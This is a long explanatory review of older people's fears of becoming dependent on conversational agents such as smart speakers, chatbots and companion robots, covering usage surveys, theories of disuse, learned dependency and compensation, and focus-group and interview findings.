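# Older people's dependence on conversational agents: fears about thinking, human contact and control

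## What the worry is, and which agents and users it concerns

A conversational agent is software that people use by talking or typing in ordinary language. Examples include Amazon's Alexa, ChatGPT and an animated coach on a tablet that asks about the day's walk. For about twenty years, researchers, companies and health services have tried out such agents with older people, mostly to support their health, keep them company or help them go on living at home. When researchers ask older people about these agents, some say they fear becoming dependent on them.

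A man of eighty who lives alone might ask his smart speaker for the date, an actor's name or how long to boil an egg. It reminds him about his tablets and his sister's birthday. In the evening he talks to it because it is easier to reach than his friends. Each exchange is harmless, and several are useful. The worry is that after a few years of this he might no longer be able to remember his tablets by himself, and might no longer ring his sister.

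People who use today's AI systems describe the same worry. AARP, the American membership organisation for people over 50, had 19 people keep diaries about AI in May 2026 and interviewed 12 of them. One, a man called Albert in AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), feared that AI would help him so much that he could no longer manage without it. He did not want to depend on it for cooking, buying clothes, losing weight or exercise. Despite this fear, he uses AI to plan trips and look up natural remedies.

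The worry has four parts, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The first worry is about memory and judgement. Asking a smart speaker for a reminder is cognitive offloading, using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. People have long done this with calendars and shopping lists, but with agents they fear deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a machine has taken over the task. Testing for deskilling requires taking the agent away and seeing how well the person remembers or decides without it.

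The worry about physical activity is simpler. A person who can turn off the lamp and order groceries by speaking has fewer reasons to get up, and a step counter could measure any resulting drop in movement.

The fear about human contact is displacement, meaning that time with an agent replaces time with people. Testing for it requires comparing how much time a person spends with other people before and after they start using the agent. Hours spent talking to a speaker do not prove displacement, because the person might otherwise have spent them in silence.

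Losing control over one's own life is a separate worry, because a person can lose some of that control while staying sharp, active and sociable. How much control a user keeps depends largely on who starts the conversation. A reactive agent replies only when the user speaks first; a proactive agent makes suggestions unasked, such as that it is time for bed. Charles, one of AARP's participants over 80, did not want a computer controlling his home. Yet he had an AI system write the questions for a heat pump contractor and then review the bids, which suggests that he objected much less to delegating a chore than to giving up control of his home.

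These fears predate chatbots. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* (Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 interview and focus-group studies of people aged 65 and over. The technologies were mostly motion sensors, wearable monitors, remote health services and robots, and the reviewers ran their search in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Participants already feared losing their remaining abilities, human contact and their say in daily decisions. Some also said that the devices gave them more control, for instance by letting them work the lights and doors from a chair. So part of the worry is probably about being helped by any machine, whether or not it can talk.

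### Kinds of agent

Agents differ in outward form and in what produces their replies. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of research up to mid-2024, sorts them by form. A text chatbot works only through writing. A voice assistant works mainly through speech, often from a smart speaker such as Amazon Echo. An avatar has a human or animal body on a screen, and researchers call it an embodied conversational agent. A companion avatar is meant to keep the user company, while a virtual coach suggests healthy activities and follows up on them. A talking robot has a physical body in the room. Some products fit more than one of these types. Mark, another of AARP's diarists, uses his car's Bluetooth to talk to an AI chat program, which he has named Buddy, on an hour-long commute.

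For the question of dependence, the source of the replies matters more than the form.

Developers of a scripted agent write its replies in advance, along with the rules for choosing among them. ELIZA, the 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, used rules to turn keywords in what the user typed into a response. Many later health agents gave the user a short menu of answers. The commercial voice assistants of the early 2020s accepted free speech but handled a limited range of requests. An and colleagues cite a year-long study in which Alexa helped older people with daily tasks but could not keep a conversation going, and another in which older people struggled to remember the right commands. It is easier to depend on such an agent for reminders than for company or advice.

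A human-operated agent looks automatic, but a hidden researcher chooses or types what it says. Researchers use this setup, called a Wizard of Oz study, to learn how people would react to a more fluent agent than they can build. Because a person produces the replies, the results describe reactions to a hypothetical product without the errors a real one would make.

A language-model agent, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, generates each reply afresh. It uses a large language model, trained on a very large body of text, to produce a likely continuation of the conversation, a fragment of a word at a time. It can discuss almost any subject at any length, and it can make mistakes while sounding as fluent as when it is correct. Any of the four outward forms can run on a script, a hidden human operator or a language model.

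Most of the research on older people predates the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026, and it is not obvious which way this biases the findings. Scripted agents bore people and break down, so studies of them may understate how much someone could come to rely on a better agent. But some fears that people voiced about clumsy devices may fade once the devices work. An and colleagues think newer systems may fix functional faults of the older ones, but that the risk of over-dependence could persist in both.

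### Use, reliance and dependence

Researchers and participants often say "dependence" when they mean something milder. Four words are worth keeping apart.

Carrie, in the AARP study, is an example of simple use. She got a script from an AI system for a call to her internet provider and brought her bill down from $90 to $30 a month. She would still have the lower bill if the system were no longer available.

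Reliance means counting on the agent for a task. Carolyn, for example, used to forget one or two items on a list of ten, and now relies on AI to remember for her.

A person becomes dependent on an agent when they do worse, or feel unable to cope, without it. For example, a woman who managed her own medication for years before a smart speaker began reminding her might miss three doses when her broadband fails for a weekend. Frequent use alone does not show dependence, because someone could ask a speaker for the weather ten times a day and manage just as well without it.

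Emotional dependence is reliance on an agent for comfort or company that the person finds hard to limit or go without. For example, a widower might try to stop his nightly talks with a companion app, fail, and lie awake when the service is down. Long or late conversations alone do not establish dependence. Julie, in the AARP study, talks to an AI companion called Ash at one, two or three in the morning and calls it a lifesaver. She relies on it for comfort, but nothing in her account shows that she has tried to cut down and failed.

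Dependence in this sense can leave a person better off. Someone whose memory is already failing may take her tablets when a smart speaker reminds her and miss them when it doesn't. An and colleagues note that many older people who worry about over-reliance also see the convenience of relying on an agent as their abilities decline. Dependence is harmful when the help itself caused the decline. Telling these cases apart requires a record of how the person managed before using the agent, or a comparison with similar people who had no agent.

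### The 2025 review and the people in it

An and colleagues posted their review in March 2025. They searched seven databases in May 2022 and again in June 2024 for peer-reviewed papers in English that tested or discussed conversational agents with older participants in a health context. They defined health broadly, including loneliness and everyday well-being. From the searches and the references in the papers they found, they gathered 72 papers containing 78 user studies.

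Nine of the papers recorded older people's concerns about the agents. All nine reported worries about privacy. Dependence was the second most common concern, reported in five papers, ahead of cost, stigma, ease of use and the quality of the information.

Five out of nine is a fairer figure than five out of 72, because only 26 of the user studies looked into attitudes at all, and a team measuring step counts has no reason to record a fear of dependence. But it counts papers, not people, so it doesn't show what share of older people feel this way. The category is also loose, because An and colleagues define it as worry about "over-reliance", which covers thinking, company and physical activity. Only one of the five papers involved the generation of technology that people now have on their phones, a generative AI system for reminiscing with music. The others involved a digital pet avatar, smart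 speakers in low-income housing and two virtual coaches.

Of the 72 papers, 39 are about avatars and robots, 21 about voice assistants, 11 about text chatbots and one about an agent that combines voice and text. An and colleagues left out a companion built on ChatGPT because experts had judged it and no older people had taken part.

The participants are a narrow group. The 78 studies had between 3 and 301 older participants each, with an average of about 39, and 65 studies had fewer than 50. In studies that reported gender, women made up 66% of the sample on average. Participants also tended to be more educated, though only 27 studies reported education. In only ten of those had more than half the participants stopped at high school or earlier. Just seven studies gave any information on income. Going by where the authors worked, 32 papers came from the United States, ten from Japan, and most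 of the rest from Europe and the richer parts of Asia.

The studies did not share a definition of "older". Among the 45 that reported an age range, the youngest participant's age varied from 50 to 77. Average ages ranged from about 56 to 82. A 56-year-old who still works and an 82-year-old who has stopped driving face different risks from a machine that takes over small tasks, and pooling them hides the difference. Participants' health also varied. Fourteen studies recruited people with a condition such as dementia, depression or mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves daily independence largely intact). Others excluded people with such conditions.

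Length of exposure matters more for dependence than for almost any other concern, because in a half-hour session researchers can learn that someone is afraid of becoming dependent but cannot observe it happening. In the experiments, exposure ranged from a single session of about half an hour to 388 days.

### How many older people use these agents

The most useful recent figures for the United States come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026.

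| Share of US adults, February 2026 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Have a smart speaker | 36% | 24% |
| Ever use an AI chatbot | 42% | 23% |
| Use one daily | 19% | 7% |
| Use one to search for information | 37% | 20% |
| Use one for medical advice | 17% | 11% |
| Use one for emotional support or advice | 4% | 2% |
| Use one for companionship | 2% | 1% |

In 2024, 12% of people aged 65 and over used chatbots. That share has roughly doubled in two years, although Pew Research Center changed the wording of its question in between.

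Voice assistants reach more people than smart speakers do, because they also come on phones. In February 2025 the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97 and found that 51% had used a voice assistant in the past year. Four in five of those users said it helped them live independently and safely at home, which is the opposite of the worry about dependence, though this is their own assessment.

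Estimates of overall AI use depend heavily on what counts as AI. An AARP survey in September and October 2025 found that 30% of people over 50 used AI, up from 18% a year earlier, and that 19% used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot. In an AARP survey from January 2025, more than three-quarters of respondents described themselves as at least beginners with AI. That figure is probably higher because the survey also asked about things like predictive text.

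Use among older people is considerably lower in Europe. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that in 2025, 7% of EU residents aged 65 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 33% of all those aged 16 to 74. The survey excludes people over 74, who are the most likely to need help.

Only a small part of this use is for company. The Michigan poll found that 12% of people over 50 had ever used spoken or typed AI for "social connection", which could include asking a speaker to phone a daughter. Pew's figure of 1 or 2% is for companionship, a narrower category, and covers only chatbots. In AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), however, 68% of people over 50 worried that AI could reduce meaningful human interaction in important areas of life. Since so few have used an agent for company themselves, most of them must be worrying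 about something they have seen happen to other people or have only imagined.

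## How reliance could weaken or support ability: the theory

Psychologists were debating whether help weakens older people long before smart speakers existed. Their theories grew out of research on crosswords, nursing homes and concert pianists, and ethicists later added arguments about care robots. Applying these ideas to conversational agents means reasoning by analogy, and some of the analogies are better than others.

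### Disuse

In the simplest account of deskilling, people lose an ability because they rely on a device and stop practising. For example, a woman might ask her smart speaker to remind her about her tablets. Because the reminder always comes, she stops going over the day's doses in her head and no longer leaves the box by the kettle. Her own ways of remembering weaken, so she needs the reminder more, leaves more of her remembering to the speaker and practises even less. Cognitive offloading is only the first step in this process. Laboratory experiments can test that step within an hour, but the feared loss of ability would take months or years.

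Lindenberger, Lövdén and colleagues (2008), in *Psychological Principles of Successful Aging Technologies*, made the same argument about satellite navigation. The device helps a driver find her way today, but she may get worse at finding it herself if she never has to. They noted that London taxi drivers, who navigate a difficult city for a living, differ from other people in the size of a brain region involved in spatial memory. They speculated that years of relying on navigation aids might shrink such regions. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the taxi drivers had navigated more than usual, and nobody had observed what happens to people who stop.

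The disuse argument rests on the popular belief "use it or lose it". The psychologist Timothy Salthouse examined the evidence for this belief in *Mental Exercise and Mental Aging* (2006). He accepted that mentally active older people do better on tests of thinking, but they may also have done better at thirty. Bridge may have kept seventy-year-old players sharp, or they may play it because they have always been sharp enough to enjoy it. To distinguish these explanations, Salthouse proposed checking whether the gap between active and inactive people widens with age. It should widen if mental activity slows decline, but if the active people simply started higher, both groups should decline at the same rate.

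In most of the data, mental ability declines with age at a similar rate in people who exercise it a lot and people who exercise it less. Salthouse combined five studies of crosswords, with 1,021 adults. The keenest quarter spent about ten hours a week on crosswords and the least keen about one, yet reasoning scores fell with age at much the same rate in both groups. Architects were better than other people at working out how folded paper would look, but both groups lost 4.4% of their accuracy per decade. Even older academics, many of whom still did 60 hours of scholarly work a week, showed clear decline.

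Comparisons like these cannot rule out other differences between the groups, but randomised trials can. The largest trial Salthouse discussed was ACTIVE, with 2,832 people aged 65 to 94. Some received ten training sessions in memory, reasoning or mental speed, and the rest received none. People improved at what they had practised and hardly at all at anything else, and their advantage shrank over the next two years. Salthouse called the mental-exercise hypothesis "more of an optimistic hope than an empirical reality". He still advised people to behave as though it were true, because mental activity is often enjoyable and he knew of no evidence that it does harm. A British study published in the BMJ twelve years later had similar results. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that people who had stayed mentally active began their decline from a higher level, but may have declined no more slowly.

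The sociologist Carmi Schooler thought Salthouse's standard was too strict. In *Use It—and Keep It, Longer, Probably*, Schooler (2007) argued that mental exercise should be judged by whether it leaves a person thinking better than they otherwise would, for long enough to be worthwhile. An example from Salthouse himself supports this. Someone who scores 6 points above the level needed to live alone and loses 3 points a year will reach that level in two years. If their score were first raised by 3 points, they would take three years to reach it, even though they would decline just as fast.

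Schooler also had data from a survey that had followed the same people since 1964, in which complex work appeared to improve people's thinking, more so in older workers. Salthouse had doubted the survey's measure of thinking because scores barely fell with age. Schooler replied that this was true only of men who had stayed in work throughout, and that scores fell in the full sample.

Schooler's standard is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent. A man who forgets to take his medication has a problem whether his memory has declined faster than average or was weaker to begin with. But neither side had studied people who used a machine to do a mental task for them.

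The ACTIVE results are probably better evidence about that case than the argument over slopes. If ten sessions of memory practice do little for reasoning, giving up one kind of remembering will probably not harm reasoning much. But the gains faded once the training stopped, as they would if people lost a particular skill by not using it. Krampe and Ericsson (1996), in *Maintaining excellence*, found something similar in older expert pianists. Their general mental speed had dropped like anyone else's, but they had kept their musical skills to the extent that they had gone on practising. Salthouse objected that each group contained only twelve pianists. People could plausibly lose a specific skill that they hand over to an agent, but the evidence that this would weaken their minds more generally is weak.

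### Doing well with help and managing without it

Help may still be worthwhile even if relying on it weakens a person's unaided ability. In an invented example, a man remembers his pills on 60% of days by himself and on 95% of days with a reminder. After a year of reminders, his unaided rate has fallen to 45%.

No reminder works every day. Suppose the speaker works on 97% of days and fails on the other 3%, when he has to manage alone. The share of days on which he takes his pills is then

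(0.97 × 0.95) + (0.03 × 0.45) = 0.935, or about 93.5%.

That is 341 days a year, compared with 219 when he had no reminder. He would still take his pills more often than before if the speaker were far less reliable. If it works on a share *r* of days, he takes his pills on 0.95*r* + 0.45(1 − *r*) of all days, which is more than the 60% he managed without a reminder whenever *r* is above 30%.

While the speaker keeps working, his lost ability makes little difference. If he could still remember his pills unaided on 60% of days, he would take them on about 94% of days overall, so he loses less than two days a year. If he loses the speaker permanently, because the company drops the service or he moves into a home without it, he takes his pills on 164 days a year, 55 fewer than before he ever had a reminder.

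He can therefore get better at the task with help while getting worse at it without help. His doctor may care mostly about the 93.5% with help. The man himself may also care about the 45% without it, because he travels or because he dislikes needing a machine for something he used to manage alone. Both views are reasonable. How much the unaided figure matters depends partly on the drug, since missing a blood thinner is more serious than missing a vitamin, and partly on how likely he is to lose the speaker.

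The speaker may not have caused the fall from 60% to 45%, either. If similar men without reminders dropped from 60% to 50% over the same year, ageing or illness would account for ten of the fifteen points he lost.

### Learned dependency

People can also stop doing things they are still able to do. Around 1980 the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues began recording, moment by moment, the interactions between nursing home residents and the people around them. Baltes, Burgess and Stewart (1980), in *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, studied how staff responded to residents' self-care during the morning routine. Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, observed 36 residents and 17 staff.

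A later study, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence in elderly nursing home residents* (Baltes and colleagues, 1983), followed 40 residents for 14 days at a time, on three occasions three months apart. It found that other people consistently responded with support when residents acted dependently in looking after themselves, but showed no consistent response when residents managed by themselves. The pattern was similar for men and women, for healthier and sicker residents, and for newcomers and long-stayers. The eCampusOntario textbook *Living Arrangements* calls these two responses the "dependence-support" and "independence-ignore" scripts.

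Suppose a resident can button her own cardigan, but a carer comes only if she sits and waits, then does up the buttons and chats for a minute. After enough mornings, she stops doing it herself. She still has the ability at this point, although she may later lose it through disuse.

Observations like these cannot show that the attention caused the dependence, since frail people both act more dependently and need more support. Studies that change how carers respond provide better evidence. Baltes and Carstensen (1996), in *The Process of Successful Ageing*, report that dependent residents went back to looking after themselves when carers gave them prompts, time and rewards. The blogger oc1dean (2018), in *Induced disability in nursing home*, reposted the abstract of a trial in which residents did a simple jigsaw puzzle. One group improved, while another got worse, ended up below the control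 group and found the task harder. The researchers warned that overly intrusive help can produce "learned helplessness", a state in which people stop trying because their efforts no longer seem to matter.

Margret Baltes interpreted the nursing home pattern differently. She and Carstensen wrote that dependency can secure social contact. On this view, the woman who waits with her cardigan open gets company by waiting, so she is far from helpless.

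A reactive agent repeats the nursing home pattern almost exactly. It answers immediately when the user asks what day it is, and stays silent when she works it out herself. It is always available, so she has no reason to try first. Baltes and Wahl (1992), in *The dependency-support script in institutions*, extended the idea from institutions to community settings, where most people who use agents live.

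The analogy is weakest for the reward, because the residents got a person's attention for waiting, and a scripted voice that reads out the date is a poor substitute. A language-model agent that answers warmly and asks about her morning might be a better one, but the nursing home studies cannot show whether it is. Developers can also change how an agent responds more easily than a manager can change the habits of 17 carers. They could have it offer a hint before the answer, or connect it to a pillbox sensor so that it comments when she takes her tablets unprompted.

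### Compensation

The strongest case for relying on an agent also comes from Margret Baltes. She and the psychologist Paul Baltes developed a model of how people age well despite their losses, called selective optimisation with compensation. *On the Incomplete Architecture of Human Ontogeny* (Paul Baltes, 1997) illustrates it with the pianist Arthur Rubinstein, who at 80 explained in a television interview how he still played so well. He played fewer pieces (selection), practised them more (optimisation), and slowed down just before the fast passages so that they would sound faster (compensation).

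Compensation means reaching the same goal by other means. Baltes and Carstensen's examples include hearing aids, memory aids, a hired cook and a companion who does the writing. A smart speaker that gives reminders fits this list. Help with one task leaves more effort for others, so depending on help with some tasks may let people stay independent in the things that matter to them. Paul Baltes, following Margret Baltes, called this use of dependence "a compensatory must" in old age.

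An experiment that Lindenberger and colleagues describe suggests why saving mental effort might matter more with age. Adults in their twenties, forties and sixties learned to memorise lists of 16 words, then did so while sitting or standing still and again while walking round a narrow track. Walking reduced the older adults' memory performance much more than the young adults', probably because the older adults had to pay more attention to their steps. People who need that attention for walking have good reason to hand over other mental tasks when they can.

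But using an aid takes effort too. Lindenberger and colleagues argue that a device helps only if it saves more effort than it takes to operate, and if the user sees it that way. The older people who struggled to remember Alexa's commands were probably putting in more effort than they saved. Language-model agents take less effort to operate because people can phrase a request however they like, though checking a fluent answer for mistakes is a new kind of work.

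The compensation argument has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how people use the effort they save. A man who no longer has to keep track of his appointments might spend that effort on his allotment, or he might watch more television. Second, Baltes and Carstensen thought that older people often live in surroundings that aren't challenging enough, and an agent that takes over more chores could make this worse.

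The model is also hard to prove wrong because almost any goal fits it. If a man lets an agent plan his meals and then gives up cooking, he may have chosen to concentrate on something else, or he may just have lost the ability to cook. To test the model fairly, researchers would need to ask him beforehand how he wanted to use the effort he saved.

Help can still leave room for practice. Lindenberger and colleagues suggest combining support with challenge, so that a task stays just within the user's reach. For example, an agent could give the first letter of a neighbour's name before the whole name. This would keep some of the benefit of help and avoid some of the disuse, but it would annoy anyone who just wanted the name.

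Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From digital companionship to capability building*, apply a similar idea to comfort. An agent that calms someone every night supports them, but it builds an ability only if they become better at calming themselves when the agent is not there. Zhou and colleagues think that agents could strengthen or erode abilities, depending on the person, the system and how the person uses it. Their paper is theoretical and reports no data from users.

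### Whether an agent replaces people or leads to them

An agent can displace human contact without taking up much time. Loneliness is unpleasant, and it prompts people to ring a friend. If an agent eases the loneliness, the call may never happen, even though it would have been more satisfying than the conversation with the agent.

Displacement can also happen without the older person choosing it. *In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argued that even if robots could do some of the work in aged care, pressure to save money would leave older people with less human contact. Families could also reduce contact. A son who knows that his mother has something to talk to may feel less guilty about skipping a Sunday visit. *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies* (Felber, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 156 papers on technology in older people's homes,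 54 of which discussed human versus artificial relationships. Fear that robots would replace human carers was common, and one concern was that relatives would withdraw from caring.

The opposite hypothesis, stimulation, is that an agent prompts more human contact. Zhou and colleagues suggest that older people could use an agent to rehearse a difficult conversation or to find out what is going on nearby. Success would give them the confidence to do more. An agent could also simply remind a man that it is his sister's birthday and dial her number.

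Both hypotheses could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. Which one applies may depend on what keeps the person from seeing others. If it is shyness, forgetfulness or not knowing what activities are on, an agent might help. It would do little for a man whose friends have died, and it could become a reason for him to stop looking for new ones.

Margret Baltes's work suggests a further danger. If dependence brings people company, an agent that makes them less dependent on others may also leave them with less company. A daughter who rings each morning to check that her father has taken his tablets probably also asks how he slept. Once a smart speaker reminds him, she no longer needs to ring, so he may hear from her less, even if he takes his tablets more reliably.

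The number of people a user sees is not enough to show whether an agent has harmed their social life. According to Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory, older people deliberately let acquaintances go and keep the few relationships that matter most to them, and are often more satisfied as a result. A user who sees fewer people after getting an agent may have lost a friend or chosen to leave a committee. Studies of companion agents often measure loneliness, which is a separate outcome because someone can feel less lonely while seeing fewer people.

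### Control

The best-known argument about control concerns robots. In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) raised six ethical concerns about robots that help older people with daily tasks, monitor their health and safety, or keep them company: less human contact; feelings of objectification and loss of control; loss of privacy; loss of personal liberty; deception and infantilisation; and the question of when older people should be allowed to control the robots themselves.

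They list the feeling of losing control separately from the loss of liberty, and the distinction matters. Suppose a proactive agent tells a man at ten each evening that it is time for bed. He can ignore it, though he may feel he is being treated like a child. If his son then changes the settings so that the television turns off at ten, the man has lost some liberty.

He could also lose control without anyone imposing anything on him. If the agent always has a sensible suggestion for dinner, he may stop asking himself what he would like and get out of the habit of deciding, even though he could easily refuse each suggestion.

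Sharkey and Sharkey thought that, with foresight and careful guidelines, robots could reduce older people's dependence and create more opportunities for social contact. In another text from the same year, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) weighed society's duty of care against individual rights, and held that the right balance depends partly on a person's mental faculties, since a cooker that turns itself off may be a reasonable precaution for someone with dementia but insulting to someone without it.

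The best reply to the worry about control is that people delegate things all the time without giving it up. A man who employs an accountant still decides what to do with his money. Baltes and Carstensen call it "proxy control" when people let someone else handle a task so that they can keep pursuing their own goals. Felber and colleagues found that some papers described technology as empowering, while others reported fears that it would take over. Several recorded older people's wish to be able to switch it off easily.

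This reply works only if the person chose the arrangement and could take the task back. Disuse can undermine the second condition. The man may be free to switch off his agent and run his own diary again, but after five years he may no longer be able to. Delegating the task would then have led, through deskilling, to a loss of control that nobody intended.

The argument about robots applies only partly to conversational agents. A chatbot cannot lift someone out of a chair or block a doorway, but it can persuade, and an agent connected to the lights, locks and heating can also control them. Language-model agents probably raise the risk of gradual drift because they can offer a plausible suggestion about almost any decision.

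### What a study could check

Each mechanism leads to expectations that a study could find to be wrong.

| Mechanism | Expected if it is real | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Users' unaided performance falls further than that of similar non-users, mainly on tasks the agent took over | Users and non-users decline equally |
| Learned dependency | Users ask for help with things they can still do, and ask less when the agent responds differently | Requests match real difficulty, whatever the agent's response |
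| Compensation | Users do more, or do better, at a goal they named beforehand | The named goal gets no extra time or effort |
| Displacement | Time with other people falls, especially where the agent removed a reason to call or visit | Time with other people holds steady or rises |
| Stimulation | Calls, visits and outings increase, and some follow directly from use of the agent | Users talk to the agent more and to people no more than before |
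| Loss of control | Users accept suggestions they disagree with, or relatives change settings without asking | Users go on refusing suggestions and changing the settings themselves |

Some of these effects could cancel out in an average. If an agent leads half its users to see more people and the other half to see fewer, a trial that reports only the mean will find no effect. To detect both changes, researchers would have to predict before the trial which users would see more people and which would see fewer, for example by recording who already had friends nearby.

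The timing of the unaided test matters too. The woman who stopped leaving her tablets by the kettle will probably miss some in her first week without the speaker, even if her memory is as good as ever, because she has lost that routine. If a month later she misses no more doses than she did before she had the speaker, she had just got out of the habit. If she is still missing doses, and similar women who never had a speaker are not, it becomes much more likely that her memory has weakened from disuse.

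## Focus groups and interviews: what older people fear

Researchers often ask older people about conversational agents before they have a working one to show, so the answers are about an imagined machine. These answers show what people think they would lose, but not whether reminders weaken memory or companion agents replace friends. A woman who fears that her judgement will weaken has a different objection from one who fears that her daughter will stop visiting, even if both say they don't want to become dependent.

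### A virtual coach that nobody had used

While planning a virtual coach for people in the years around retirement, Santini, Stara and colleagues (2021) recorded fears about decision-making (*User Requirements Analysis of an Embodied Conversational Agent for Coaching Older Adults*). The coach would appear as an avatar on a phone or tablet and encourage healthy habits.

The team held two rounds of focus groups in Austria, Italy and the Netherlands in 2019, with 45 people in spring and 60 in autumn. All the Austrians and Italians in the autumn groups had also taken part in spring. The average age was about 60, and only 21 of the 60 autumn participants had retired. Another 25 were still working, and 14 were colleagues or relatives, whom the researchers included because they knew the others' habits and worries. Some of the people the researchers quote were around 40.

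In the first round, the researchers showed comic strips of a smartphone avatar in everyday places such as a bedroom, a park or a café. In the second, they showed mock-ups of the app. They had planned a third round in which people would try the system, but the pandemic prevented it, and people didn't use the coach until a later trial.

Participants in all three countries agreed on three risks: the coach might stigmatise its users as old, violate their privacy, or take over their thinking and decision-making. The worry about privacy was partly about control. A 57-year-old Austrian man said he would go crazy if a system were permanently controlling him.

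Many participants thought the coach would start to take over decisions if it was too proactive and intrusive. A 66-year-old Italian woman spoke of a "violation of decision-making capacity". "Violation" usually refers to a wrong done by someone else, and rarely to losing a skill through lack of practice. The researchers' name for this risk covers thinking as well as deciding, but the participants' fears sound more like being ordered about than losing skills.

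Their reasons had a lot to do with retirement, which Italian retirees saw as a chance to be masters of their own time. One woman of 64 no longer wanted schedules or programmes, and thought a device which "pounds me all day" would show no respect for her freedom. Most participants in all three countries wanted the coach to make suggestions only when asked. Its manner also mattered to an Austrian woman of 40, who thought the avatar sounded like a senior teacher with a raised finger.

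Italian participants wanted reminders about blood tests and screening appointments, and Dutch participants suggested a quiz to keep older people's brains active. They did not assume that an agent must weaken its user, but someone who wants a quiz can still object to a coach that decides when she should do it.

In January 2021, during the pandemic, the researchers asked the participants for a telephone interview, and 27 agreed. Some who had been suspicious of the coach were now more open to it. An Italian woman of 63 thought it could have helped her remember to move while she was stuck at home. But many of the others declined because they weren't interested in discussing a system that was still theoretical, so the people who agreed were probably keener from the start, and the change in attitude may be smaller than it appears.

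The sample was narrow in other ways. All the workers had white-collar jobs, everyone already used smartphones and tablets, and in Austria and Italy the researchers recruited mainly through their own organisations and contacts. Someone who has never owned a smartphone might worry more about being unable to use the coach than about obeying it. *A Digital Coach Promoting Healthy Aging among Older Adults* (2020), from the same Italian institute, also drew on 15 older workers, retirees and colleagues in Italy in 2019. They were probably the same Italian participants, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

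### Thinking and remembering

The fear of thinking less is clearer in research on smart speakers. Chung, Winship and colleagues (2022), in *Engaging Low-Income Seniors in Participatory Design of Smart Speaker Applications for Wellness*, held five focus groups with 25 residents of low-income senior housing, most of them African American. A 2023 article by Chung's team in *The Gerontologist* also reports on 25 participants, all living alone, and probably describes the same groups. According to An and colleagues, these participants feared that once they got used to fast answers from a speaker, they would be less motivated to think critically and learn new things.

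This fear is about losing the motivation to think, even when the ability remains. A woman who wonders when her local bridge opened might once have asked a neighbour or looked through old photographs. She still could, but it hardly seems worth the trouble when a smart speaker will answer in two seconds. This is closer to the learned dependency that Baltes saw in nursing homes than to a failing memory. The fear applies more strongly to language-model agents, because a chatbot can do more than supply the date. It can also do the critical thinking involved in comparing two accounts of why the town built the bridge and judging which is more convincing.

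An and colleagues report that the same participants' most important reason for wanting a speaker was to get help in an emergency such as a fall. Calling for help by voice doesn't replace an ability that anyone wants to keep in practice, so wanting this function is consistent with fearing the quick answers.

Wolfe, Oh and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 65 to 84 in the United States for *Caregiving Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Older Adults and Their Preferences* (2025). Afterwards, a researcher helped each of them ask Amazon's Alexa for a recipe, a trivia game and the news. Some participants feared that technology would take over their daily tasks and that their minds would decline as a result. A woman called Gwen compared memory to a muscle and said, "if you don't use what you have, you lose it". Salthouse found little evidence for this popular belief, at least as a claim about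 the mind in general.

Participants also thought that technology encouraged laziness and that relying on it reflected badly on a person's character. Even Christine, who liked her robot vacuum cleaner and other devices, was "almost embarrassed" by how easy her life was compared with her parents'.

The moral objection needs a different answer from the fear of decline. If a trial found that people who had used reminders for five years remembered just as well without them as people who had never used any, that ought to reassure someone who fears losing her memory. It wouldn't answer someone who thinks a capable adult should remember her own appointments, because she never claimed that reminders harm memory.

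After she eats, Gwen herself sets her phone to remind her at two-hour intervals to take her vitamins. Perhaps she sees a difference between an alarm that she sets and a system that keeps track of things for her. If so, her distinction roughly matches the one that theories of disuse imply, since she still has to remember to set the alarm. Or she may not think of her phone as the kind of technology she was worried about.

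Some older Australians spoke bluntly about their fear that technology would harm their minds. *Older Adults’ Perspectives of Smart Technologies to Support Aging at Home* (Street, Barrie and colleagues, 2022) reports on five four-hour World Cafés, events where small groups move from table to table, held in 2019 with 84 people aged 55 and over. Participants discussed smart homes, household robots, wearable devices and driverless cars, so their comments about thinking apply to chatbots only by extension. One woman worried that "you'll stop thinking, you'll lose motivation". At another event, a man said that technology shouldn't make people useless, a woman replied that they would get Alzheimer's quicker, and another added that they would probably die quicker.

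The participants in that exchange don't distinguish between getting out of the habit of remembering, losing the ability to remember, and developing Alzheimer's disease. Finding that smart speaker users had forgotten their pill routines would confirm the mildest fear, that people get out of the habit, but wouldn't show whether using the devices leads to Alzheimer's.

### Sitting still

An and colleagues report that Santini's participants also feared becoming inactive because an agent would do everything for them, and give the example "bring me the slippers". That example does not appear in Santini and colleagues' 2021 article, which reports that participants wanted the coach to encourage exercise.

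In interviews in Switzerland, participants worried that people who relied on Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, would become less able to do things for themselves. Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, interviewed 116 people between 2021 and 2023: 45 older people receiving care (average age 87), 31 family caregivers and 40 professional caregivers. Participants saw a picture and a YouTube clip of Pepper, which is 1.2 metres tall and moves on wheels.

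Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, had already analysed the interviews with 67 German speakers from the same project. One older person said it would be good to get up now and then to fetch a glass of water, but that with a Pepper in the house they would ask it to bring the water instead.

Another older participant in the project wanted the same service, but imagined being bedridden. A robot that brings water to someone who cannot get up is compensation in Baltes's sense, but it removes one of the day's few reasons to walk if the person can still get to the kitchen. Interviewers who ask whether people would like a robot to fetch things therefore learn little about attitudes to dependence unless they also ask what state of health each person is imagining.

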